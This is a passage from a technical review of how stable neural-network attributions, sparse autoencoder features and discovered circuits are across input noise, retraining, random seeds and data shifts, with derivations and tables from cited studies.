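Averaging runs can therefore raise agreement between ensembles much faster than agreement with the truth. Suppose single runs correlate at 0.3 both with one another and with the true structure. Averaging ten of them raises the correlation between ensembles to 0.81, but the correlation with the truth only to 0.49, and adding more runs cannot raise it above 0.55. This matters for the test that Majdandzic and colleagues devised for real DNA, where they used the average attributions of 50 networks as a stand-in for the unknown answer. If the correction moves a network's attributions closer to that average, it removes differences between networks, but the test would count a mistake common to all 50 as correct.

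## Curvature bounds on how far attributions can move, and their tests

Averaging reduces the differences between runs after training. One can also try to limit in advance how far an attribution can move by controlling the curvature of the function the network computes.

Curvature here means how fast the input gradient changes as the input changes. For example, the function $f(x)=x_1x_2$ has gradient $(x_2,x_1)$. At the input (1, 0.9) the gradient is (0.9, 1), so the second feature ranks higher. At (0.9, 1) the gradient is (1, 0.9) and the ranking reverses, although the output is 0.9 at both points. A linear function has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere.

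With many inputs, one can measure curvature by the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, $\lVert H\rVert_F$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If this norm never exceeds a number $H^*$, then

$$\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x')\rVert\le H^*\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

because each small step from $x$ to $x'$ changes the gradient by at most $H^*$ times the length of the step. In the example the norm is $\sqrt2$ and the two inputs are 0.14 apart, so the limit is 0.2. The actual change is 0.14.

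This inequality concerns input robustness, not retraining stability. Input curvature also differs from the loss curvature that Saether and colleagues measured.

### Weight decay and slightly altered inputs

An imperceptible change to an image can sometimes make its attribution map look completely different while barely changing the class scores. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for ways to train networks to resist this. Their main theorem relates input curvature to the size of the weights. For a single hidden unit with incoming weight $b$, outgoing weight $a$ and activation function $\phi$, the output is $a\,\phi(bx)$ and its second derivative is $ab^2\phi''(bx)$. Halving both weights therefore divides the largest possible curvature by eight.

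Deeper networks multiply such factors together. Take a fully connected network with $D$ layers and weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_D$, and suppose that the first and second derivatives of the activation function never exceed $s_1$ and $s_2$ in size. Then

$$\lVert H\rVert_F\le\sum_{m=1}^{D}\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{m}\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2\prod_{l=m+1}^{D}\lVert W_l\rVert_F\Big)\,s_1^{D+m-2}\,s_2.$$

Weight decay tends to shrink every norm on the right-hand side of the bound. In a three-layer network, halving all the norms divides the bound by at least 16.

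ReLU units need separate treatment because ReLU has a kink at zero, where its second derivative does not exist. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. The product of the layers' weight norms limits the size of each jump, so weight decay helps here too, but the total change in the gradient between two inputs also depends on how many borders lie between them. Softplus, $\phi(z)=\tfrac1\beta\ln(1+e^{\beta z})$, is a smooth replacement for ReLU. Its second derivative is at most $\beta/4$, so a smaller $\beta$ lowers the limit on curvature.

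To test the prediction about weight decay, Dombrowski and colleagues trained a convolutional ReLU network at five strengths of decay on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and correlated each noisy image's gradient map with that of the original. The noise levels below are percentages of the pixel range.

| Weight decay | Test accuracy | Correlation at 0.5% noise | Correlation at 2.5% noise | Average weight norm |
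|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.75% | 0.73 | 0.32 | 30.8 |
| 0.00005 | 86.38% | 0.77 | 0.36 | 23.3 |
| 0.0005 | 88.63% | 0.84 | 0.45 | 11.4 |
| 0.005 | 86.10% | 0.89 | 0.62 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 81.41% | 0.89 | 0.64 | 3.6 |

The maps became more robust as decay rose, and accuracy stayed comparable from 0.00005 to 0.005. At 0.01, the strongest setting, accuracy fell by almost five points and the correlations hardly improved. An analyst choosing by accuracy alone would pick 0.0005 and get a correlation of 0.45 at the higher noise level, instead of 0.62 at 0.005.

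These results support the direction of the prediction, but the tests used random noise, whereas a manipulator would search for the most damaging change. The bound is also loose. For six layers with weight norms averaging about 30, it is many billions of times larger than the curvature that Dombrowski and colleagues measured.

Lower curvature does not always mean a more robust map. In networks with softplus ($\beta=10$), raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.005 cut the average Hessian norm from 504 to 9.5 and raised the correlation at 2.5% noise from 0.34 to 0.64. Penalising the Hessian directly, without weight decay, gave a higher norm (21.5) but also a higher correlation (0.73), at about the same accuracy. This is probably because weight decay shrinks the gradient as well as its changes. Correlation ignores size, so it depends on how much the gradient changes relative to its length, whereas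 the bound limits only the absolute change.

Penalising input curvature explicitly can make training about four times as slow, so more recent work has looked for faster ways to lower it. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that a larger learning rate is enough. Large steps steer training away from sharp minima of the loss, and under idealised assumptions about training near convergence, lower loss curvature implies lower input curvature. Their experiments with image classifiers supported this for gradient-based attributions. The benefit often failed to carry over to attributions based on attention weights, which are the shares of weight a transformer gives to different parts of the input. Larger learning rates allow attention to concentrate on fewer parts, which makes the attention map easier to disturb.

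Training on perturbed inputs can also improve one kind of robustness while worsening another. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training made gradient maps less sensitive to input noise. But the maps changed more relative to changes in the network's output scores, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during training partly reversed the damage to the explanations.

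### Retraining when the data shift

Companies retrain their models as new data arrive, and an explanation given before the update may no longer hold. A bank might tell an applicant that a low salary led to the refusal, and then retrain its model, after which the credit score matters more. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) derived a limit on how much such an update can change the model's weights, and then a limit on how much it can change the input gradient.

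They assume that the loss includes a penalty $\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, so that $\gamma$ is half the $\lambda$ of the earlier formulas, and that the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum. They also assume that training on a given dataset always ends at one unique minimum. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the weights before and after the data shift, and let $d$ be the average distance between old and new examples when one pairs them as closely as possible. On the new data, the loss at the old weights is at most $\ell d$ higher than it was on the old data, where $\ell$ is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the inputs. The penalty makes the loss curve upwards in every direction, so at a distance $r$ from the new minimum the loss is at least $\gamma r^2$ above its lowest value. Combining these two facts gives

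$$\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert\le\sqrt{\frac{\ell d}{\gamma}}+C,$$

where $C$ is small if the lowest losses on the two datasets are nearly equal. Apart from $C$, quadrupling the decay halves the limit.

The next step converts movement of the weights into movement of the gradient. For a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and standard normal inputs, the average change in the input gradient is at most

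$$\big(\lVert\theta\rVert+\beta P(\theta)\big)\,\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert,$$

where $\beta$ is the maximum curvature of the activation function and $P(\theta)$ is the square root of the summed squares of all products of an incoming and an outgoing weight. Both $\lVert\theta\rVert$ and $P(\theta)$ are averages over the straight line from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$.

The limit thus depends on the size of the data shift, the first model's sensitivity to its inputs, the strength of weight decay and the curvature of the activation function. Weight decay raises the loss curvature, so a shift in the data moves the minimum less. It also keeps the weights small, so the gradient changes less when the minimum does move. Lowering the activation function's curvature also makes the gradient less sensitive to this movement, but doesn't reduce the movement itself.

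Meyer and colleagues tested these predictions on three tabular datasets, using networks with five layers of 50 units. In one test they trained on World Health Organization data from before 2012 to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median, then retrained from scratch on data from all years. The appendix to *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* also reports how far the models agreed on the features with the largest gradients. In the table, "top-feature agreement" is the share of top features that both models had in common with the same sign, and "identical sets" is the share of test cases in which all the top features and their signs matched.

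| Network | Gradient distance | Top-feature agreement | Identical sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no decay | 0.295 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| ReLU, $\gamma=0.001$ | 0.150 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| ReLU, $\gamma=0.01$ | 0.003 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Softplus $\beta=10$, $\gamma=0.001$ | 0.102 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Softplus $\beta=5$, $\gamma=0.001$ | 0.076 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

Both weight decay and lower curvature improved stability, while test accuracy before the shift stayed between 91.5% and 93.9%. However, what a user would see improved much less than gradient distance did. Strong decay cut the gradient distance about a hundredfold but raised top-feature agreement only from 0.63 to 0.73. The smoothest softplus network had 25 times the gradient distance of the strongly decayed network but slightly higher top-feature agreement. As in the CIFAR-10 results, smaller gradients probably account for much of the fall in distance.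 Decay did more to stabilise the direction of effects, and the share of test cases in which every top feature kept its sign rose from 0.80 to 0.95.

Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover a change of seed. If the data stay the same, $d$ and $C$ are both zero, and the bound implies that two runs end with identical weights, because the theorem assumes a unique minimum, which real networks generally do not have. In the experiments, each retrained network started from the same random weights as the original, because earlier work had shown that attributions change with the seed.

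Runs can agree because they share a starting point. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examines a variant of the sparse autoencoder that researchers had reported to be stable across runs. All runs began with the same feature directions, and training largely preserved them. When the runs started from different random directions, they ended about 0.35 apart, against 0.17 for a standard sparse autoencoder. A shared start could also explain some of the stability that Meyer and colleagues measured. They found that gradients agreed better with a lower learning rate, larger batches or fewer passes through the data, and suggest that the two training paths then have less opportunity to diverge. Fine-tuning, which starts from the old model's trained weights, kept the weights closer together than retraining from scratch did, but it may also carry over whatever was arbitrary about the first model.

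### Noise added when explaining

SmoothGrad adds its noise only after training. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, defined it, for $n$ noisy copies of the input, as

$$\hat g(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

They found that noise of 10–20% of the pixel range usually gave the clearest maps, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Training the networks on noisy images also sharpened the maps, and adding noise both in training and when computing the maps gave the most coherent ones. They judged this by eye and did not compare retrained networks.

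Adding noise during training can stabilise attributions in cases where SmoothGrad's noise does not. The two earlier runs on identical inputs ended at weights (1.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 1.7). Each model is linear, so its gradient is the same at every noisy copy, and SmoothGrad returns (1.7, 0.3) for one run and (0.3, 1.7) for the other at any $\sigma$. Independent noise during training would have moved both runs towards equal weights, because it acts as a penalty on the gradient.

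For a nonlinear network, SmoothGrad does change the attribution. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that, as the number of noisy copies of the input grows, SmoothGrad approaches the ordinary gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over Gaussian noise added to the input. If the output never exceeds $F in absolute value and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, this smoothed gradient changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of movement in the input, so doubling $\sigma$ divides the bound by four.

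Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, derived a corresponding limit for changes in the training data. They consider two training sets of $n$ examples that differ in a single example, and networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with shrinking steps. They assume bounded weights and inputs and a smooth loss. For each training set they take the expected distance between a run's map and the average map over all runs and datasets, and they define the stability error as the largest possible difference between these two expected distances. If $E_0$ is their limit on this error for the plain gradient, the limit for SmoothGrad is

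$$E_0\left(\frac{k}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(1+q)},$$

where $k$ depends on the weight norms and $q$ is the maximum loss curvature multiplied by a constant that sets the step size. Ye and Farnia summarise this as an improvement by a factor of $1/\sigma$, but that is exact only when $q=0$. With $q=1$, doubling the noise lowers the limit by 29%. When $\sigma$ is smaller than $k$, the limit is no better than the one for the plain gradient.

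Smoothing reduces fidelity, which Ye and Farnia define as closeness to the unsmoothed map. Their upper bound on the difference between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps grows in proportion to $\sigma$ and to the square root of the number of inputs. Very strong smoothing makes the stability error vanish, but for a bounded output it also shrinks every gradient towards zero, so the maps agree because they are all nearly blank. Ye and Farnia suggest using less smoothing to find the cause of a particular misclassification and more to find general patterns in the data.

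Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet50 networks, a standard design, on separate sets of 500,000 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, because retraining an image classifier for every possible replacement of one example would take far too much computation. They also compared published networks with different training recipes or architectures. They measured structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical maps, and the Jaccard index of the 500 highest-ranked pixels. The noise was 15% of the pixel range. Each cell gives the score for the plain gradient, then for SmoothGrad.

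| What differed | Structural similarity | Jaccard index, top 500 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| Training recipe | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
| Architecture: ResNet50 and Swin-T | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
| Architecture: Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap of top pixels in every comparison, even though the theorem does not cover these differences between networks. The agreement was still low. A Jaccard index of 0.122 means the two networks shared about 109 of their top 500 pixels, up from about 57. Structural similarity improved less consistently, and for integrated gradients it fell from 0.268 to 0.242 in the comparison of Swin-T with ConvNeXt-T.

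SmoothGrad did much better on Meyer and colleagues' tabular data, where top-feature agreement was about 0.94 with or without weight decay. Their networks had at most 23 inputs, and the two networks in each pair started from the same weights, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

Ye and Farnia's theorem does not limit disagreement between seeds either, because their stability error compares expected distances over all runs. Suppose half the runs on a dataset produce the attribution map (1.7, 0.3) and half produce (0.3, 1.7), and that replacing one example leaves these proportions unchanged. Every run is then equally far from the average map, (1, 1), before and after the replacement, so the stability error is zero even though the seed determines which feature ranks higher.

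### Whether smooth functions agree after retraining

Dombrowski and colleagues found that weight decay and softplus made attributions more robust to changes in the input, and Meyer and colleagues found that they made attributions more stable across retraining. This is the best support here for treating the two properties as related. However, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that larger learning rates made gradient attributions more robust to changes in the input, while Meyer and colleagues found that they made gradients differ more after retraining. The studies used different data and networks, so this conflict is not conclusive, but it is a reason not to infer one property from the other.

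A short calculation shows when low curvature should help. Suppose two trained networks never differ by more than $\epsilon$ in their outputs near some input, and neither has a second derivative larger than $\kappa$ in any direction. Comparing their outputs a distance $t$ to either side of the input limits the difference between their slopes to $\epsilon/t+\kappa t$. The best choice of $t$ is $\sqrt{\epsilon/\kappa}$, which gives

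$$\text{difference in slope}\le 2\sqrt{\epsilon\kappa}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\kappa=1$, the slopes can differ by at most 0.2. Smooth networks that make nearly the same predictions must therefore have similar gradients, but only in directions where their predictions agree out to distance $t$. Good test accuracy can show this agreement only where there are data.

Identical inputs violate this condition. Linear models with weights (1.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 1.7) have the same slope when both inputs rise together, but opposite slopes when one rises and the other falls. Both have zero curvature, so further smoothing cannot reduce the difference between them. Bhusal and colleagues' one-layer bound has the same limitation. For a model $h(w\cdot x)$, the gradient changes by at most $\max|h''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2$ per unit of movement in the input, which is zero for any weights when $h$ is linear.

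Strongly correlated inputs leave almost as much freedom in the weights as identical inputs do. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and let the target be $x_1+x_2$. Models with weights (1.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 1.7) both have a mean squared error of 0.0098, about 0.25% of the target's variance. A little noise in the target could make an error of that size hard to detect, yet the two models would rank the inputs in opposite orders. As with identical inputs, a weight penalty favours the even split, (1, 1), but a penalty on input curvature is zero for all three models.

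## How far interpretations differ when only the random seed changes

Researchers measure the effect of the seed by training a network several times with the same data and settings but different seeds, then comparing the interpretations. These may disagree because the trained networks differ or because the interpretation method adds random variation, as LIME and most SHAP estimates do. Applying the method twice to one network measures the method's variation alone.

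Attributions from retrained networks can disagree because the method is noisy or because the networks differ, and a short calculation separates the two. Suppose that applying a method twice to one network gives attributions that correlate at 0.9, and that the attributions of two retrained networks correlate at 0.4. If the method's noise is independent each time, the noise-free attributions of the two networks correlate at about 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, so differences between the networks cause nearly all the disagreement. If the same-network correlation were only 0.5, the estimate would be 0.8, and the method's noise would cause most of the disagreement. Attention weights and gradients need no such correction, because they are the same every time for a given network and input.

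### Attributions of retrained networks

In 2019 Madhyastha and Jain trained convolutional and recurrent text classifiers on seven datasets, using 10 random seeds for each classifier, and repeated some comparisons with 100. They interpreted the classifiers with attention weights, gradients and LIME. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds, and all three methods varied in much the same way. LIME's random sampling may have added to its variation, but the differences in attention and gradients must come from the networks.

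Interpretations varied more between seeds on some datasets than on others. Attention was least stable for hospital notes about diabetes, which averaged 1,858 words, and gradients followed the same pattern. Interpretations of film-review sentences, which averaged 19 words, were among the most stable. Long notes may be less stable because they contain more interchangeable words.

Madhyastha and Jain also proposed a remedy, aggressive stochastic weight averaging. The procedure keeps a running average of the weights after every training step,

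$$\bar\theta_t=\bar\theta_{t-1}+\frac{\theta_t-\bar\theta_{t-1}}{t},$$

and at the end of each pass through the data it replaces the network's weights with that average. Training then continues from there. A variant updates the average only after larger-than-usual changes in the weights. In one example, both versions cut the relative entropy between the attention distributions of different seeds, a measure of how far two distributions differ, by about 60%. Relative entropy can fall merely because attention becomes more evenly spread, but the overlap of the top fifth of words improved too. The paper's headline figure, a 72% reduction, refers to the spread of accuracy across seeds and not to the interpretations. Accuracy itself changed little in most cases, though for the convolutional network on the diabetes notes it fell from 87.4% to 85.9%.

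Averaging over the steps of a single run cannot remove a difference that persists throughout the run. In the example of two identical inputs, the gap between their weights stays at 1.4 from the first step to the last, so the averaged weights also differ by 1.4, and the seed still determines which input ranks higher.

Watson and colleagues changed one source of chance at a time and measured the consistency of the resulting attributions on a classifier-based scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full). For a fully connected network that recognises handwritten digits, SHAP attributions scored 0.066 when only the seed changed, 0.062 when only the order of the training examples changed and 0.069 when only the dropout rate changed. For a larger network that looks for fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, changing the seed gave 0.33 with SHAP and 0.20 with integrated gradients. The X-ray networks all started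 from the same kind of pre-trained model, which may have made their attributions more consistent.

A support vector machine, a classifier whose training problem has a single best solution, scored 0.94 on the digits with the same SHAP procedure. This suggests that SHAP's sampling noise is not the main reason for the networks' low scores.

Because this test is so severe, scores near zero do not show how large the differences are. For four convolutional networks trained on digits with different seeds, the classifier used to tell runs apart was right 97–98% of the time. Watson and colleagues also computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of SHAP values, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The divergence was between 0.73 and 0.82, so these differences were probably not small.

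Runs might also disagree because some seeds produce less accurate networks. To limit this, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, trained 200 classifiers to sort French newspaper articles into news and opinion, then kept the 100 most accurate. The best and worst of these did not differ significantly on the 1,000 test articles, though at an accuracy of 90%, a gap of about 1.9 percentage points could pass this check. They then compared explanations only for articles that all 100 networks classified the same way. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer to the words. This method involves no sampling, so the differences between explanations again come from the networks.

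Bogaert and colleagues started all the classifiers from the same pre-trained language model. They fine-tuned all its weights in one version, and froze it and trained only the final classifier in the other. Interpretations of the frozen version were much more stable. For one text of 51 words, the seven words ranked most important in each of the 100 frozen networks included only 10 different words in total, while the explanations of the fine-tuned networks together highlighted most of the words in the text. The frozen networks differ only in their final classifier, so their agreement does not show that repeating the pre-training from scratch would lead to the same words.

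Bogaert and colleagues measure stability by correlating each run's attributions with the average of the other runs. This gives higher numbers than comparing runs in pairs. If two single runs correlate at $r$, a single run's correlation with the average of $M$ others is

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{\big(1+(M-1)r\big)/M}},$$

which approaches $\sqrt r$ as $M$ grows. A correlation of 0.7 with the average therefore corresponds to only about 0.49 between two runs, and anyone who trains a single network faces the lower figure.

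Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tried to separate the effects of the seed, the model and the attribution method. They fine-tuned two language models, BERT and ModernBERT, with 10 seeds for each dataset, and applied six attribution methods. Three of the datasets consisted of random sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels, so no position in the text should have received more credit than any other. For each run, they recorded the position of the highest-ranked token in each test text. They measured the distance between the runs' distributions of these positions on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance between seeds was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, more than choosing positions at random would produce.

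The attribution method could matter even more than the seed. On sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients from the ten ModernBERT networks weighted some positions much more than others, with a distribution 0.66 away from an even spread. For LIME on the same networks, the distance was 0.07. The gap cannot come from the networks, so at least one of the two methods has a positional bias of its own.

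Kamp and colleagues also trained the models on a real task, detecting statements about causes, which both learned almost perfectly. The distance between seeds was then only 0.03–0.15. The drop is partly due to a coarser measure, since they recorded which of three sentences contained the top word instead of which of 20 tokens. Training on a real signal rather than random labels plausibly also makes what a network learns depend less on chance. Explanations of individual texts could still differ between two runs at a distance of zero. For example, the top word could be in the first sentence for a third of the texts in each run, but for different texts.

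### Why networks can agree on outputs and differ inside

Neuroscientists often use a trained image classifier as a model of the brain's visual system, and many studies have relied on a single network. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) tested whether the choice of network matters. They trained ten copies of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting weights and keeping the order of the images the same. All ten reached between 84.4% and 85.9% accuracy.

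Mehrer and colleagues compared networks without matching their neurons. They showed each network 1,000 test images and computed how much each layer's responses differed between the two images in each of the 499,500 possible pairs. For each layer, they then correlated two networks' lists of differences and squared the result. This measure, representational consistency, is 1 if the relative differences between images are the same in both networks.

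The first layers of the ten networks were highly similar. Average consistency across all 45 pairs of networks fell with depth, to 0.44 in the last layer. This was about as low as for networks trained on separate sets of photographs of the same categories. The lowest value was 0.71 for a second design and 0.62 for AlexNet, which was trained on a much larger collection.

The networks represented categories much more consistently than individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to each category before comparing networks, consistency in the last layer rose to 0.88. The training task requires a network to separate cats from dogs, but it does not determine which cat images the network should represent as similar.

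Mehrer and colleagues trained ten networks at each of nine dropout rates and found that dropout made the networks more alike. Consistency in the last layer peaked at 0.65, when dropout switched off 60% of the units, so about a third of the variation was still not shared between networks. Dropout pulled the images of each category closer to the category's centre, and the centres were already consistent between networks. At a rate of 80%, the centres were less consistent, at 0.74, and overall consistency fell. The experiments used the same weak L2 penalty throughout, so they provide no evidence about the effect of weight decay.

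Consistency was highest after the first pass through the training data and fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.91 across passes. This correlation is for one network design over the course of its training. Moderate dropout raised both test accuracy and consistency, so more accurate networks do not always agree less.

A small example shows how networks can compute the same function with different neurons. Let the target be $x_1+x_2$, and let each network have two linear hidden units:

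- Network A has hidden units $x_1$ and $x_2$, and adds them with weights 1 and 1.
- Network B has hidden units $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_2-x_1)/\sqrt2$, and combines them with weights $\sqrt2$ and 0.

Networks A and B give the same output for every input, and B's hidden layer is A's rotated by 45 degrees. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, no hidden unit in A has a correlation above 0.71 in absolute value with any hidden unit in B. A researcher who required a correlation of 0.8 would conclude that the networks share no units. But a comparison based on Euclidean distances would find perfect agreement, because the distance between any two inputs is the same in both hidden layers.

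Network B's second hidden unit is another source of disagreement in the example. The network's output does not depend on this unit, so the unit could compute anything without affecting a prediction. Changing it would alter the distances between inputs, so even the distance-based comparison would show a difference. The arrangement of images within a category can also vary, as long as the network can still separate the categories.

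Rotation alone cannot explain the differences Mehrer and colleagues found between networks trained from different seeds. Their main results used a correlation-based distance, which some rotations change. With Euclidean distance, which no rotation changes, consistency between networks in the last layer was higher, but still only 0.74.

More recently, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small language models trained with different seeds and found a similar pattern. Two-dimensional maps of the models' internal structure had strikingly similar overall shapes, although some features differed for unknown reasons. The researchers analysed only one of the four models closely.

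### Retraining a sparse autoencoder on a fixed language model

A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's internal activity $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h\approx\sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ are the directions and most of the coefficients $z_j$ are zero. Researchers interpret each direction, or feature, by looking at the texts for which its coefficient is large. Retraining only the autoencoder with a new seed tests this tool, not the language model.

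*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two autoencoders that differ only in random seed, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one-to-one to maximise average similarity. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which is its direction $d_j$. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner under both vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

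Only 42% of the features met this standard. The figure was 30% for an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. Training more autoencoders on Pythia only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.10. A single autoencoder therefore misses some features that researchers would want to know about.

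Larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the overlap between the features that autoencoders learned from different seeds, while longer training raised it. An older design, which uses ReLU units and penalises the total size of the coefficients, was more stable than one that keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients, even when both used equally few features at a time.

Paulo and Belrose also point out that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, started from the same seed. A study that matched features across layers using that collection may therefore have found more agreement than it would have if the seeds had differed.

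Features that change with the seed may still lie in a region that stays similar. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty could point in any direction, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the eighty almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions within a plane can reconstruct the same activity about equally well, so the seed determines which set the autoencoder learns. The low-dimensional regions that the unstable features occupied still agreed across seeds better than chance. In such a case, a researcher can report the region with more confidence than any single direction in it.

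The amount of training data matters too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared their features with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. For Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, the table shows the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's standard. BatchTopK is a type of sparse autoencoder that keeps only the largest coefficients.

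| Training tokens | ReLU design | BatchTopK design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The autoencoders' performance depended far less on the amount of data. In one ReLU configuration, replacing the language model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 99.3% of the model's predictive performance when the autoencoder was trained on 5 million tokens, and 99.5% when it was trained on 500 million. We therefore can't infer that features are reproducible from good reconstruction, any more than we can infer that an attribution is reproducible from good test accuracy.

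Ghosh and colleagues varied the data but not the seed, and their autoencoders may well have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs they print as examples, the feature has the same index in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent. If the autoencoders did start from the same weights, changing the seed as well would probably lower the percentages in the table.

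They also prove that, under certain conditions, autoencoders trained on part of a dataset and on all of it converge to the same features as the dataset grows. One condition is that the best possible solution is unique apart from the order of its features. That condition appears to fail for the twenty features in the plane, so more data might not settle their directions.

### Circuits in one network and across networks

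A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that reproduces a particular behaviour of the whole network. Researchers look for circuits to explain how a model performs a task, and a single network can contain many of them.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports an exhaustive search of a small XOR network with two hidden layers of three units. The network contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. There were on average 535.8 consistent ways to assign logical operations such as AND or OR to a circuit's units, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of one network. The researchers then trained networks of different widths with different seeds. The median number of explanations rose from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had only one explanation.

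Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Input noise lowered the number of perfect circuits but raised the total number of explanations, so in these networks it did not help narrow them down to one.

Repeating the analysis might not reveal this ambiguity. A search that always returned the first of the 85 circuits would give the same result every time on that network, even though the choice of that circuit would be arbitrary.

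Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, so researchers estimate how much each connection matters. They run the model on an input, replace the signal on one connection with its value from an altered input, and record how much the output changes. They average this change over many examples and keep the connections with the largest averages. Because the exact calculation is slow, most studies approximate it with gradients.

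*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much circuits vary when the model stays the same. The study covered GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The researchers resampled the original examples with replacement to make 100 datasets, and used each one to search for a circuit in the model. The average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections.

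Some of this variation comes from the model and some from the method. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each connection and found that it varied between inputs, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. This variation comes from the network, which uses its connections differently for different inputs. With the gradient approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, and the extra variation comes from the method.

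Changing the search settings could produce circuits with almost no overlap. In one comparison on the Llama model, a circuit of nine connections and another of six shared only one connection. However, both were poor explanations, since neither matched the full model's answer on more than a third of the inputs. The circuits from resampled data also disagreed with the full model, on 44% of inputs on average. Circuits that match the full model more closely might be more stable.

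Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. They add that instability alone does not prove that several circuits are equally valid, because more data or a better approximation might reduce the instability.

Later work supports that caution. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a search method that substantially reduces how much the discovered circuit varies between resampled datasets. Rewording the prompts still changed the circuit. Differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits in the model, so a better search method cannot remove that variation.

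Some circuits are quite stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three searches, with different seeds and different examples, for the circuit that distinguishes animate from inanimate things. The Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was between 0.8 and 1. Three searches are far fewer than 100, but the result shows that circuit discovery does not always produce the low overlap that Méloux and colleagues found.

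All these comparisons come from repeated searches of the same trained model, but a circuit can also change when researchers retrain the model. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes small language models trained to process nested brackets. The main findings held in four harder versions of the task, each trained from its own random start. But one additional seed led to a model that had comparable accuracy on brackets far apart and used a different circuit, in which first-layer attention did the specialised work that second-layer attention did in the other models.

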